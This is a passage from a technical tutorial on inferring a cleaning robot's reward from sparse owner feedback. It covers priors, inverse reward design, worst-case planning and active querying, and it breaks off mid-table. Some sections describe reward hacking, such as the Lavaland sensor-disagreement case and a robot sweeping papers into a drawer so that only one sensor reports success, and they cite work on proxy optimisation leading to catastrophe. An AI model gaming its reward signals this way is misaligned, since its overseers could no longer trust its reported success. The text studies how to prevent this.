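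| Typical owner: every weight has mean 1 | 0.38 | 2.29 | −0.91 | 2.68 |
| Earlier feedback: desk has mean 2, variance 0.25 | 1.91 | 0.87 | −2.33 | 2.78 |

The last column barely changes, because the owner's praise was evidence about that sum. But the desk weight ranges from −0.16 to 1.91. The robot would tidy the buried desk only under the last prior, and would finish quickly under all the others.

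A broad, symmetric prior treats the owner as equally likely to like or dislike a feature. Sumers and colleagues chose a variance of 25 for their game because players had seen objects worth between −10 and 10 in practice rounds, and this variance puts about 95% of the probability in that range. But symmetry depends on how the engineer lists the features. If "desk" becomes two features, "papers stacked" and "pens put away", the desk as a whole gets twice as much credit as speed for the first afternoon. Units matter too. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same bell-curve prior for every coefficient. Wrists vary much less than waists, so this prior was loose for the waist coefficient but tight for the wrist coefficient, which it pulled from −1.86 to −1.45.

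A very wide prior is not a safe default either. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey of about 3,000 people in which the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3. Under a flat prior, this result gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents in general have a higher share of girls. Known differences in the sex ratio between groups are usually half a percentage point or less, and a prior that allows for differences of up to about one point reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.2.

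A sparse prior assumes that only a few features matter. The argument for it is that the options people choose between differ in countless ways they don't care about. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that someone who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet. For the cleaning robot, the sparse prior in the table makes "speed alone matters" the most likely single explanation, at 34%. That would be a poor guess if the owner cares a little about everything.

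Other people's preferences can provide a prior for someone the robot has never met. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each chatbot user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions and learns the starting weights from many users. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit a few of one user's choices, tests them on that user's other choices, and moves the shared starting point so that the next adjustment works better. The starting point then acts as a prior mean, because a few examples can't move the weights far from it.

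Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is known. The prior is whatever mix of rewards the training tasks contained. This can work well. A simulated robot arm learned from gestures that only reached towards a target, yet it picked up an object and carried it about 82% of the way to the goal, compared with 90% when it trained on the true reward. But the method's guarantee holds only if people behave in use as they did in training and their wishes come from the same mix of rewards.

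Sumers and colleagues compare their network to a cleaning robot that learns at the factory before adapting to its owner. Because they swapped the colours and shapes in its training examples, the network could learn what "good job" usually refers to without learning that most people like pink. A robot maker could do the same, using other owners' remarks to learn how people give praise while keeping a wide prior over what they want.

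This owner's earlier feedback has the advantage of reflecting the right person's preferences. In the table, the owner had once judged the desk on its own, which settles the direction that the two later remarks leave open. Sumers and colleagues pass the posterior from each round to the next in this way. Earlier feedback helps only if it covered something different from the later remarks. If it was about the same two runs, the original prior carries over unchanged in the open direction, where it can be mistaken for something the owner taught the robot.

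#### A language model's guess

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people want from cleaners, so one could be asked to guess the weights. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested such guesses on the kind of regression the robot uses. They described each problem to a model and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. On 18 problems chosen by fixed rules, centring the prior on the guess helped on six and hurt on four. When they removed the feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 every time, so any benefit came from what the names meant.

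Asking the models repeatedly doesn't help, since the average of 20 guesses was no more accurate than one. The errors in repeated guesses had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even across companies and rewordings of the prompt. A robot that treated the 20 guesses as independent would become far too confident. Much of the shared error arose because the models estimated each feature's effect alone, while a regression needs its effect with the others held fixed. For example, if tidy desks and clean floors usually go together, a model might attribute to each the pleasure people take in both.

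The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable too, so Zou and Liu used the data to set how closely to follow the guess. Compared with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, this cut the harm from a wrong guess to about a quarter. However, their main tests used at least 20 data points, and the robot has two. Even many more remarks on the same runs would test the guess only in the directions those runs cover. If a language model correctly guessed the combined effect of desks and speed on the reward, the method could also closely follow its guess about how that effect divides between them, which the data had not tested.

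### Three systems that put language into the prior

#### Masking what doesn't matter

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues use a language model to decide which features to ignore. The robot arm's state consists of 19 numbers, including the positions of its gripper, the laptop and the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction that came with a demonstration and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward model if its output moves:

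penalty = |r(state with one irrelevant number changed) − r(state)|

If the reward is a weighted sum, changing a number by ε changes the reward by its weight times ε, so the penalty grows with the size of the weight, much as it would under a prior that peaks at zero. The engineer's variance of 0.25 on the vacuum is a milder version of the same idea. Deleting the number amounts to setting the variance to zero, and no later evidence can restore the number.

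In simulation, deleting the marked numbers worked poorly when the language model supplied the masks, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty worked despite mistakes in the masks. A baseline that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

The method also uses GPT-5 to try to clarify vague instructions. Given "Stay away" and a demonstration, GPT-5 compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path and suggests what the person was avoiding. In tests where only one feature mattered, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Masks based on the vague instruction included 91% of the relevant numbers, but only about half of what they marked was relevant. Clarifying the instruction before making the mask raised that share to 71% and the F1 score from 0.670 to 0.783, compared with 0.882 for instructions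 that were already clear.

#### Letting people edit the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues work with choices between two options, each represented by 4,096 numbers with no obvious meaning. A language model generates reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. The preference model learns weights only for these ten dimensions, and this restriction acts as a strong sparse prior.

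People then help to set the centre of the prior. After each choice, the program displays three conclusions it would draw, such as that the person likes emotional films. In one version people keep or remove each conclusion, and in another they change its level on a scale from "skip" to "love". The program averages these answers into a vector w̄ and finds the weights w that minimise

error on the choices + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

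The last term pulls the weights towards what the person endorsed, and μ sets how strongly. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on held-out choices for 450 people judging dilemmas and 449 choosing films.

| Addition | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep or remove conclusions | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
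| Change the level of conclusions | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from the choice of dimensions, before any editing. Keeping or removing conclusions helped with dilemmas but not with films, where the small loss could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't explain the difference. In this version, removing a conclusion counts as zero, so a person who dislikes emotional films can't express that, as they could by moving the level.

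The prior helped most after a few choices, and its advantage shrank as choices accumulated. The prior could also be too strong. The researchers set μ to 2 during the experiment, but when they later tuned it on the dilemmas, they almost always preferred a value between 0.01 and 1.

#### Editing the list of features

*Masked IRL* and *From Weights to Words* fix the raw inputs in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead revises the list of features whenever a person corrects the robot. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics, and mask a feature for a nearby bowl that no longer seems relevant. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

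In seven navigation tests, the method earned between 91% and 100% of the possible reward, on a scale where the worst route scores 0. A method that could only add features fell to 59%, and one that could only remove them fell to 43%. The 12 participants in a user study rated the full method higher than both for understanding what they meant.

The method formally starts with a uniform prior over feature lists, but in practice the language model picks the new list directly, so its common sense acts as the prior. The paper acknowledges that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The user study couldn't measure how badly it fails, because the researchers assigned every participant a sensible preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The method also uses words only to decide which features matter, so it can't use "Stay even further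 away from the laptop" to infer how much further.

#### What carries over to "good job"

All three systems rely on feedback that contains more information than a bare evaluation. "Stay away" gives a direction, an edited conclusion identifies a dimension, and a complaint about coffee mentions a laptop. Their accuracy figures therefore don't apply to vague feedback such as "good job".

Comparing a path with the shortest one is much less informative for feedback than for demonstrations. A person who demonstrates a detour chose it for a reason, so the detour is evidence about what they want. But the person giving feedback didn't choose the cleaning robot's run, so its differences from the usual run mostly reflect how the robot tends to behave.

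Soft masks carry over well because a robot with little evidence needs some view of which features matter but should be able to revise it. Displaying conclusions in words also carries over well, since an owner who would never write a list of preferences might still correct a line on the robot's screen that reads "You don't mind whether I vacuum."

### The owner who isn't typical

A confident prior makes the robot attribute the typical person's wishes to an unusual one. Suppose an owner has weights (2, 1, −3), and so likes a tidy desk but hates the vacuum. The manufacturer assumes that people like all three features, and gives each weight a prior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. This owner would say what the robot heard, "good job" and then "not great", but the robot would still estimate the weight on vacuuming at +0.46. The owner would have to say "not great" after that run four times before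 the estimate turned negative. With the same mean and a variance of 4, once is enough. If the owner is polite and softens every complaint, the estimate might never turn negative.

The manufacturer can fairly argue that a prior that accurately describes its customers gives them the best results on average, and that a wider prior would make most of them teach the robot things it could have guessed. But the same few people get worse results each time. Cai and colleagues observe that ordinary training neglects users with unusual needs because it lowers the average error by favouring the majority. They give more weight to the users whose preferences are hardest for the model to learn. This can help only people who resemble someone in the training data.

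Wider priors are the simplest remedy. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that the more confident priors suggested by language models were often worse than the vaguer ones. A manufacturer can also combine the two kinds of prior. Zou and Liu had safer results with a mixture that shifts its weight towards whichever prior better predicts the data. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 90% probability to its owner fitting the confident prior and 10% to the broad one. The 90% falls to 73% after the first two remarks and to 36% after a second "not great" for the same run, at which point the robot's estimate for the vacuum is −0.83. A typical owner still gets most of the benefit of the confident prior, while an unusual owner has to complain twice instead of four times.

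A wide prior leaves the robot appropriately unsure about the open direction. The owner can help there by checking what the robot has inferred, but this has limits. In the film experiment, people clearly preferred the profiles that included their keep-or-remove edits, although those profiles predicted their choices no better. An owner's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is right, and a specific correction is more useful.

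The robot can also report how far the prior decided the result. Kallioinen and colleagues do this by making the prior slightly stronger or weaker, doing the same to the evidence, and comparing the answers. If the answer responds to the prior but hardly to the evidence, the data say little about it. If it responds to both, the prior and the data may be in conflict. They advise checking combinations of weights as well as single ones, which is essential here. With the original prior and two remarks, the variances are:

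| Combination of weights | As computed | Prior twice as strong | Evidence twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best informed, (2, 1, 1)/√6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Open, (1, −1, −1)/√3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The second row responds only to the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior until such signs disappear, since the influence of a prior chosen for good reasons may be justified. For the cleaning robot, the useful response is to tell the owner that their praise supports valuing a quick, tidy run at about 2.5, but that the split between quick and tidy is an assumption from the factory-set prior.

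## Using inverse reward design when the situation is new

One morning there are loose papers on the desk. The desk held only cups and pens on the two afternoons the owner judged, so the robot has no feedback about moving papers. It still has time to tidy the desk quickly, as it did when it earned its "good job", but it would have to move the papers. Some owners would be pleased, but others would lose their place in a week's work.

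*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for new situations. It treats a written reward function as evidence about the reward its designer intended, but only for the settings the designer had in mind when writing it.

### A reward written for one setting

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target and expects it to cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that treats her reward as complete will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

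What Alice wrote is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the reward she intended. Where there is no lava, a reward that ignores lava and a reward that forbids it produce the same behaviour, so she could have written either. A robot that knows where she tested her reward should therefore treat both as equally well supported by it. The observation model puts this into a formula:

P(proxy | w, training setting) ∝ exp(β × w·f̃)

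Here w denotes the intended weights, and f̃ denotes the average feature counts of the runs the robot would produce in the training setting if it followed the proxy. The more a proxy leads to behaviour the designer wants in that setting, the more likely the designer is to choose it. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, just as it measured how good a speaker was at choosing words.

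Suppose the cleaning robot's owner sets it up with an app, in a room where it can do exactly two of its three features. The app has three settings, one for each possible run, and the owner picks the one that makes the robot tidy the desk quickly. If β is 1 and the robot starts with equal probabilities for the four candidate owners, it reaches these conclusions:

| What the owner cares about | Worth of "desk, quickly" | Worth of "desk and vacuum" | Worth of "vacuum, quickly" | Chance of this setting | Posterior |
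|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% | 30% |
| Speed only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% | 30% |
| Desk and speed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 58% | 37% |
| Vacuuming only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6% | 4% |

The "good job" on the first afternoon left the first three candidates equally likely. The setting makes the third slightly more likely, because an owner who cared only about the desk and one who cared only about speed would each have liked another setting just as much.

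We can divide each row into owners who don't mind the robot moving their papers and owners who give that a weight of −5. No run in that room moves any papers, so both kinds of owner are equally likely to choose this setting. The robot should therefore keep whatever odds it gave the two kinds beforehand.

### What else the author could have written

To get the chances in the table, the robot divides exp(β × w·f̃) by the normalising constant, which is the sum of the same expression over every proxy the designer could have chosen. Without this division, the robot would overestimate the chance that the owner likes everything. An owner with weights (2, 2, 2) values all three runs at 4, and would seem about seven times as likely as the desk-only owner to pick this setting. But such an owner would be equally happy with any setting, so the true chance of them picking this one is 33%, which is lower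 than the desk-only owner's 47%.

The constant is easy to compute with three settings. But if an engineer can write any weights, there are infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

The first draws a limited sample of proxies and works out the feature counts fᵢ that each one produces. It then adds one term for the candidate reward itself:

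Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w·f_w) + Σ exp(β × w·fᵢ)

The counts f_w come from the behaviour that is best under w. The researchers found by trial that this extra term helped. Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that it helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is usually close to the whole sum, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one that is best for it. Suppose the sample contains only the setting for a quick, tidy run. Without the extra term, every candidate owner seems certain to choose that setting, because the sample contains no alternative. With the term, the chance of choosing it falls to 50% for the desk-only owner and 12% for the vacuuming-only owner.

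The second approximation adds up over runs instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·f))^β, summed over all possible runs

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in the training setting if it followed the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. The more it trusts the designer, the larger β is. With the app's three settings and β = 1, this gives the same answers as the table.

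Adding the same counts to every run in the training environment doesn't change the inferred reward under the exact model or the second approximation. For example, if every run in that room had moved one stack of papers, the owner's choice of setting would still give no evidence about whether moving papers is good or bad.

### From a proxy reward to "good job"

This applies to praise only by analogy. Alice chooses a reward for the robot to follow, and her choice implies that the resulting behaviour is close to the best available. An owner who says "good job" is reacting to a run that the robot chose, and may only mean that it was good enough. The robot therefore can't use the formula above for praise and still needs a speaker model. The limit on scope does carry over, so approval of some runs is evidence only about the features those runs depend on.

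The regression already stays within this limit. If we add papers moved as a fourth feature, with prior mean 0 and variance 4 like the others, its weight stays at the prior because its count was zero on both afternoons.

This assumes that the prior treats papers as unrelated to the other features. A manufacturer might know that people who love a tidy desk rarely mind having their papers moved. The robot would then raise its estimate for papers whenever the owner praised the desk, but that link would come from the manufacturer's data rather than from anything this owner said. Lowering the weight of every feature that a remark leaves out, as the pragmatic model does, is a stronger assumption and would do more damage, because each compliment would make the robot more confident that the owner hates having papers moved.

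For other kinds of language, the link to reward design is closer. Sumers and colleagues treat a speaker as someone who chooses words, instead of a proxy reward, to make the listener behave well. The value of an utterance is

U = (reward in the present situation) + (H − 1) × (average reward in a future one)

where H is the number of situations the speaker has in mind. When H is 1, the speaker is in the same position as Alice, designing for one known setting. Language also lets people talk about things that aren't there. An owner can say "never move my papers" on a day when the desk is bare, and the robot then has evidence about papers before it meets any. But the model covers instructions and descriptions, and "good job" is neither.

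### Planning for an owner who might mind

Knowing that the weight on papers is uncertain doesn't by itself make the robot careful. If it chooses the run with the highest expected reward, it needs only the average weights, because

average of (w·f) = (average w)·f

The average weight on papers is 0, so moving them seems to carry no penalty. The robot would make the same choice if it were certain that the owner didn't care about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average discards the uncertainty that the inference produced.

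Their planner instead draws several sets of weights from the posterior and chooses the run whose lowest value under any of them is highest:

best run = the f that maximises minᵢ (wᵢ·f)

Hadfield-Menell relates this to value at risk, a measure of how bad things could get at a chosen level of probability. The lowest of 19 samples falls, on average, at the 5th percentile. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious, even though its beliefs don't change.

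#### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Suppose the sample contains only the owners with weights (2, 1, −3) and (0, 3, −1), and the robot must either tidy a buried desk slowly or finish quickly. The slow run is worth 2 to the first owner and 0 to the second, and the quick run is worth 1 and 3. The worst case is 0 for the slow run and 1 for the quick run, so the robot finishes quickly.

Now suppose an engineer records a tidy desk as 0 and an untidy one as −1, instead of 1 and 0. The owners' preferences haven't changed, but the slow run is now worth 0 to both owners, while the quick run is worth −1 to one and 3 to the other. The worst case is 0 for the slow run and −1 for the quick run, so the robot tidies slowly. Its decision changed because the engineer numbered the outcomes differently. A planner that used the average weights would finish quickly with either numbering.

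The trouble is that each sampled owner's valuations are consistent with one another but have no shared zero. The fix is to subtract a reference value cᵢ from each sampled owner's valuation before comparing the worst cases:

best run = the f that maximises minᵢ (wᵢ·f − cᵢ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first is the starting state, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. The second is the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, so an unsure robot tries to reproduce that behaviour. The third is the total reward available under each set of weights, measured as the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ·f) over all runs.

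The choice matters for the papers. The table uses the robot's beliefs after the two remarks and takes the 5th percentile as the worst case.

| Run | Average | Worst case compared with staying in the dock | Worst case compared with the praised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy quickly, moving the papers | 2.5 | −1.1 | −3.3 |
| Finish quickly, leave the desk | 1.9 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | −4.1 |

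A robot that plans on the average moves the papers. A robot that compares everything with staying in the dock does nothing all day, even though its owner has praised it for quick, tidy work. A robot that uses the praised run as its reference finishes quickly and leaves the papers where they are, which is the most sensible behavior of the three for a household. The largest-loss rule that Lazzati and Metelli use avoids the zero-point problem by instead comparing each run with the best alternative under the same weights.

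### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off grass where possible and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often a literal robot, which followed the proxy, entered lava with how often robots that used one of the two approximations and the worst-case planner did.

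They designed four versions of the problem:

| Version | What the robot can sense | What goes wrong for a literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava was never tested |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree during training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and grass to the other |
| Hidden terrain, raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | A formula fitted to the three known terrains gives lava an arbitrary value |
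| Hidden terrain, classifier outputs | A label of target, dirt or grass | The classifier can label lava as the target |

In the reward hacking version, training supports a proxy that relies on either sensor equally well, so the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognise. The cleaning robot could face the same problem if it had a camera that reports "clear surface" and a second sensor that reports "papers filed", and the two had always agreed. If the robot swept everything into a drawer, only the camera would report success. The drawer would be worth 0 to an owner who values filed papers at 2 and a clear surface at 0, but filing the papers is worth 2 whether the owner cares about filed papers or a clear surface.

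In the hidden-terrain versions, the designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. For raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the known terrains. Each observation consisted of 50 numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre and spread depended on the terrain, so lava produced unfamiliar readings even though no feature was labelled "lava".

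The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions with indicators. They also did well with raw observations, because many sets of weights fit the known terrains equally well and some implicitly penalise lava. Classifier outputs were much harder for every method. The paper's bar charts of lava-entry rates have a scale that runs to 40% for the two versions with indicators and to 80% for the hidden-terrain ones.

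Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results with the classifier. It labels every cell before the robot evaluates it, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as a target. The inference also uses only behaviour planned from the labels, and must work out both what reward in the raw numbers would explain that behaviour and how uncertain that reward is. This is a reason to keep the raw record of each of a cleaning robot's runs, because if its software has already labelled papers as "clutter", the robot may not detect that they are new.

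The researchers chose the planner after comparing six variants on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, so the main results for those two versions may somewhat overstate its performance. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked substantially better than taking it once for the whole route. With a limited sample, the per-step method can rely on one set of weights to penalise lava and another to penalise a different danger, whereas the whole-route method needs a single set that penalises every danger. Using the training behaviour as the reference point worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training map.

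Lava entry rates also measure only how well the method avoids harm, not how much useful work it gives up to do so, since a robot that never moved would score 0%.

### Where the method stops working

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would avoid even a giant pot of gold. Under the robot's prior, the owner is as likely to welcome having papers moved as to resent it, but the robot plans for the worst case and so considers only the resentment. If the robot always avoids papers, it may also never receive the remark that would correct this.

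The method needs the true reward, or something close to it, among its hypotheses. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. The cleaning robot has the same problem if it has no feature for papers. It can't be uncertain about a weight it doesn't have, so worst-case planning offers no protection.

The model of the designer is also simple, treating errors as independent and harmful ones as less likely than harmless ones. Real designers might repeat the same mistake, for example by always undervaluing noise, and more proxies from them would strengthen the robot's false belief. The robot must also know which setting the designer had in mind. When an owner praises a run, the robot has a record of that run but can't tell whether the owner was also thinking about tomorrow.

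The robot has to solve planning problems while making inferences, which was a bottleneck even in small grids. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that approximate planners would help scale the method up.

### When a language model writes the reward

Engineers no longer have to write proxy rewards by hand. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes systems that use a language model to turn a task description into reward code. Text2Reward revises its code in response to human feedback. Eureka trains an agent on each draft of the code, then has the language model use the results to improve it.

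This makes rewards easier to produce, but they remain tied to the settings where someone tried them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) gives a language model a user's stated preference and has it write an additional reward to go with the programmer's. The prompt restricts the model to variables already defined in the environment's code. This keeps the reward executable, but when the code has no variable for papers, the reward can't account for them, even if the language model can explain why people care about their papers.

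Inverse reward design would suit such a reward because the environment it was written for is known exactly. The observation model would need some changes, since errors now come from both the user's description and the language model's reading of it. Researchers have also begun to apply similar reasoning to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the models' objectives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses language models as the agents in grid worlds designed for safety research.

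### How much a fixed proxy would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine whether a better proxy could make all this caution unnecessary. They study a very capable agent that optimises a fixed reward for outcomes. An agent that acts without any information is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, but one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal can do enormous damage. They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold set between the values of what these two agents achieve.

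They prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy can keep the agent above the threshold only if it contains at least this much information about the true reward:

information ≥ D / p

D measures how far the threshold lies above what an arbitrary goal would achieve, and grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome is at most p, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by p accounts for the proxy's need to identify another safe outcome if the first on the list is out of reach.

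Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. In the earlier example with three quality levels, a word from an owner who only wanted to inform carried 0.35 bits, so 4 million bits would take more than 11 million such words.

The proof assumes that the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for another. That isn't true of the cleaning robot, where three weights determine the worth of every run, so one remark is evidence about many runs. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the outcomes within each group share a reward, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many remarks the robot needs to learn its three weights. It is more relevant to what the three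 features leave out, which grows as a machine becomes able to affect more of the world.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. However little information the proxy carries, some choice of proxy and some limited amount of optimisation together do better than acting without information, provided that some uninformed ways of acting would turn out better than others. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour. Using the praised run as a reference point has a similar effect on the cleaning robot. But the result proves only that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, and doesn't show how to find it.

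Limiting optimisation also limits how useful the machine can be. Marklund and colleagues suggest that learning people's preferences while the system is running might be one way to reduce the risk without limiting its usefulness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already expected that using their posterior well would depend mainly on follow-up questions.

### Asking before acting

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single choice of a proxy with a series of questions. In its example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the right flight from today's list, which is a $7 non-stop flight. None of her drafts led the assistant to pick an overnight flight, so she never thinks to penalise overnight flights.

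Ordinary inverse reward design can learn from this only that the $7 flight was best. The active version has her choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other to buying an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither today, but if she chooses the $8 flight, that shows she values avoiding the overnight flight more than saving $2.

The program picks the question with the highest expected information:

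information = (uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known)

The second term discourages the program from asking questions that Alice would find hard to answer regardless of what she wanted. A question can be a discrete query, where she chooses from a short list of complete rewards, or a feature query, where she sets the weights on one to three features, perhaps with sliders, while the program holds the rest fixed.

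The researchers tested this with simulated users in two domains. In one, an assistant chose among 100 flights described by 20 features. In the other, a robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid towards "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. The program asked 20 questions about one training environment. They then measured how much reward the program lost in 100 new environments by planning on its average estimate.

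Even with randomly chosen short lists, the program generalised better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Longer lists did better on the first question because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training, but shorter lists did better later, when only comparisons between second-best options remained. Choosing questions actively, rather than at random, improved the results further. Building each list one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists, and took less computation.

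In another test, the true reward included interactions between features, while the questions used only weighted sums of features. The program could still learn the reward if its hypotheses included interactions. Otherwise, its uncertainty shrank but it performed badly. The cleaning robot could fail in the same way if its owner likes vacuuming only after the desk is clear, and its shrinking uncertainty would wrongly suggest that it was learning the owner's preferences.

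Real people may answer less reliably than these simulated users, although Hadfield-Menell has some evidence from real people about a related method. Participants saw a robot's desired route and adjusted sliders until their reward reproduced it. They did this either for all the environments at once or for one environment at a time, in which case the program multiplied together the evidence from each reward:

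P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, setting₁) × P(proxy₂ | w, setting₂) × …

In a study with 30 people and five Lavaland maps, designing rewards for one map at a time was faster than designing one reward for all the maps together, and the resulting rewards performed better on new maps. People also found it much easier, rating it 5.49 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.35 for the other method. A study of 60 people programming a robot arm had similar results.

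In a third study, 80 people took longer to get settings right when few rewards produced the desired route, but those settings led to better rewards. Settings are easy for people when many rewards work in them, so they also reveal little. A robot that asks about only the simplest situations may therefore learn almost nothing from its owner, even if the owner finds the questions pleasant.

Mindermann and colleagues' program can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from its training environment, so no questions about a paperless desk could have prepared the robot for this morning. It needs to ask about a situation that contains papers, and it is now in one. The information formula from the earlier remarks gives 0.80 nats for asking "Shall I move these?" and 0.31 for repeating the praised run.

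If the owner replies "yes, please do", which scores +2, the weight on papers rises from 0 to 1.6, and the worst case for tidying quickly, compared with staying in the dock, rises from −1.1 to 2.0. Tidying quickly is then the best run under all three planning rules in the table. If the owner has already left for work, the robot can finish quickly, leave the papers and ask in the evening. On its current estimates, waiting leaves this owner about 0.6 points worse off, while moving the papers would leave an owner with a weight of −5 far worse off than that.

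## Testing whether the inferred reward is right

A month of steady praise for the robot's quick, tidy runs is good evidence that its owner likes those runs. It is much weaker evidence that the robot has learned the right reward weights, because wrong weights can produce exactly the same runs.

### How a wrong reward can produce good behaviour

If an owner has weights (2, 1, −3), the robot's estimates settle at (0.67, 2.33, −1.67) after many remarks on its first two runs.

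| Run | Worth to the owner | Worth under the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Desk, quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Desk only, slowly | 2 | 0.67 |
| Finish quickly, nothing else | 1 | 2.33 |
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuum quickly, leave the desk | −2 | 0.67 |

Both sets of weights rank the quick, tidy run highest, so the robot behaves perfectly in an ordinary room. The mistake does no harm until that run becomes impossible. When papers pile up on the desk, the robot finishes quickly and leaves them there, which is worth 1 to this owner, although tidying slowly would have been worth 2.

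*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent that has learned to run right behaves the same as one that has learned to get the coin.

An engineer should run the checks below in order, because a robot that fails an early check will probably fail the later ones too, where the cause is harder to find.

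### Recovering a known reward

The engineer picks the weights, writes a program that simulates the owner using the speaker model the robot assumes, and lets the robot learn from the program's remarks. If the robot gets the weights wrong, either the code has a bug or the runs weren't varied enough to identify them. For the owner above, desk plus speed should come out near 3, and desk plus vacuum near −1. If those sums are right but the individual weights are wrong, the robot needs more varied runs. If the sums are still wrong after many remarks, the engineer should look for a bug.

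The engineer also has to decide how to score the learned reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the learned and true rewards rank a large and varied set of trajectories, partly because training an agent on each learned reward would take a lot of computation. The cleaning robot has eight possible runs, which make 28 pairs, and the owner has a preference in 27 of them. The learned weights put 22 of those in the right order, reverse four and tie one. The robot would still have scored perfectly on a test of its behaviour in an ordinary room. But ranking counts a mix-up between two terrible runs as heavily as one between the best two, so it makes sense to measure both ranking and behaviour.

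### Breaking the speaker model

Next, the engineer changes how the simulated owner talks, without telling the robot. In the table, the weights are still (2, 1, −3), and the robot has heard many remarks on each of the three runs with two features. The same number of honest scores would be enough to recover the weights.

| How the owner scores | Desk, quickly | Desk and vacuum | Vacuum, quickly | Weights the robot learns | Choice when the desk is buried |
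|---|---|---|---|---|---|
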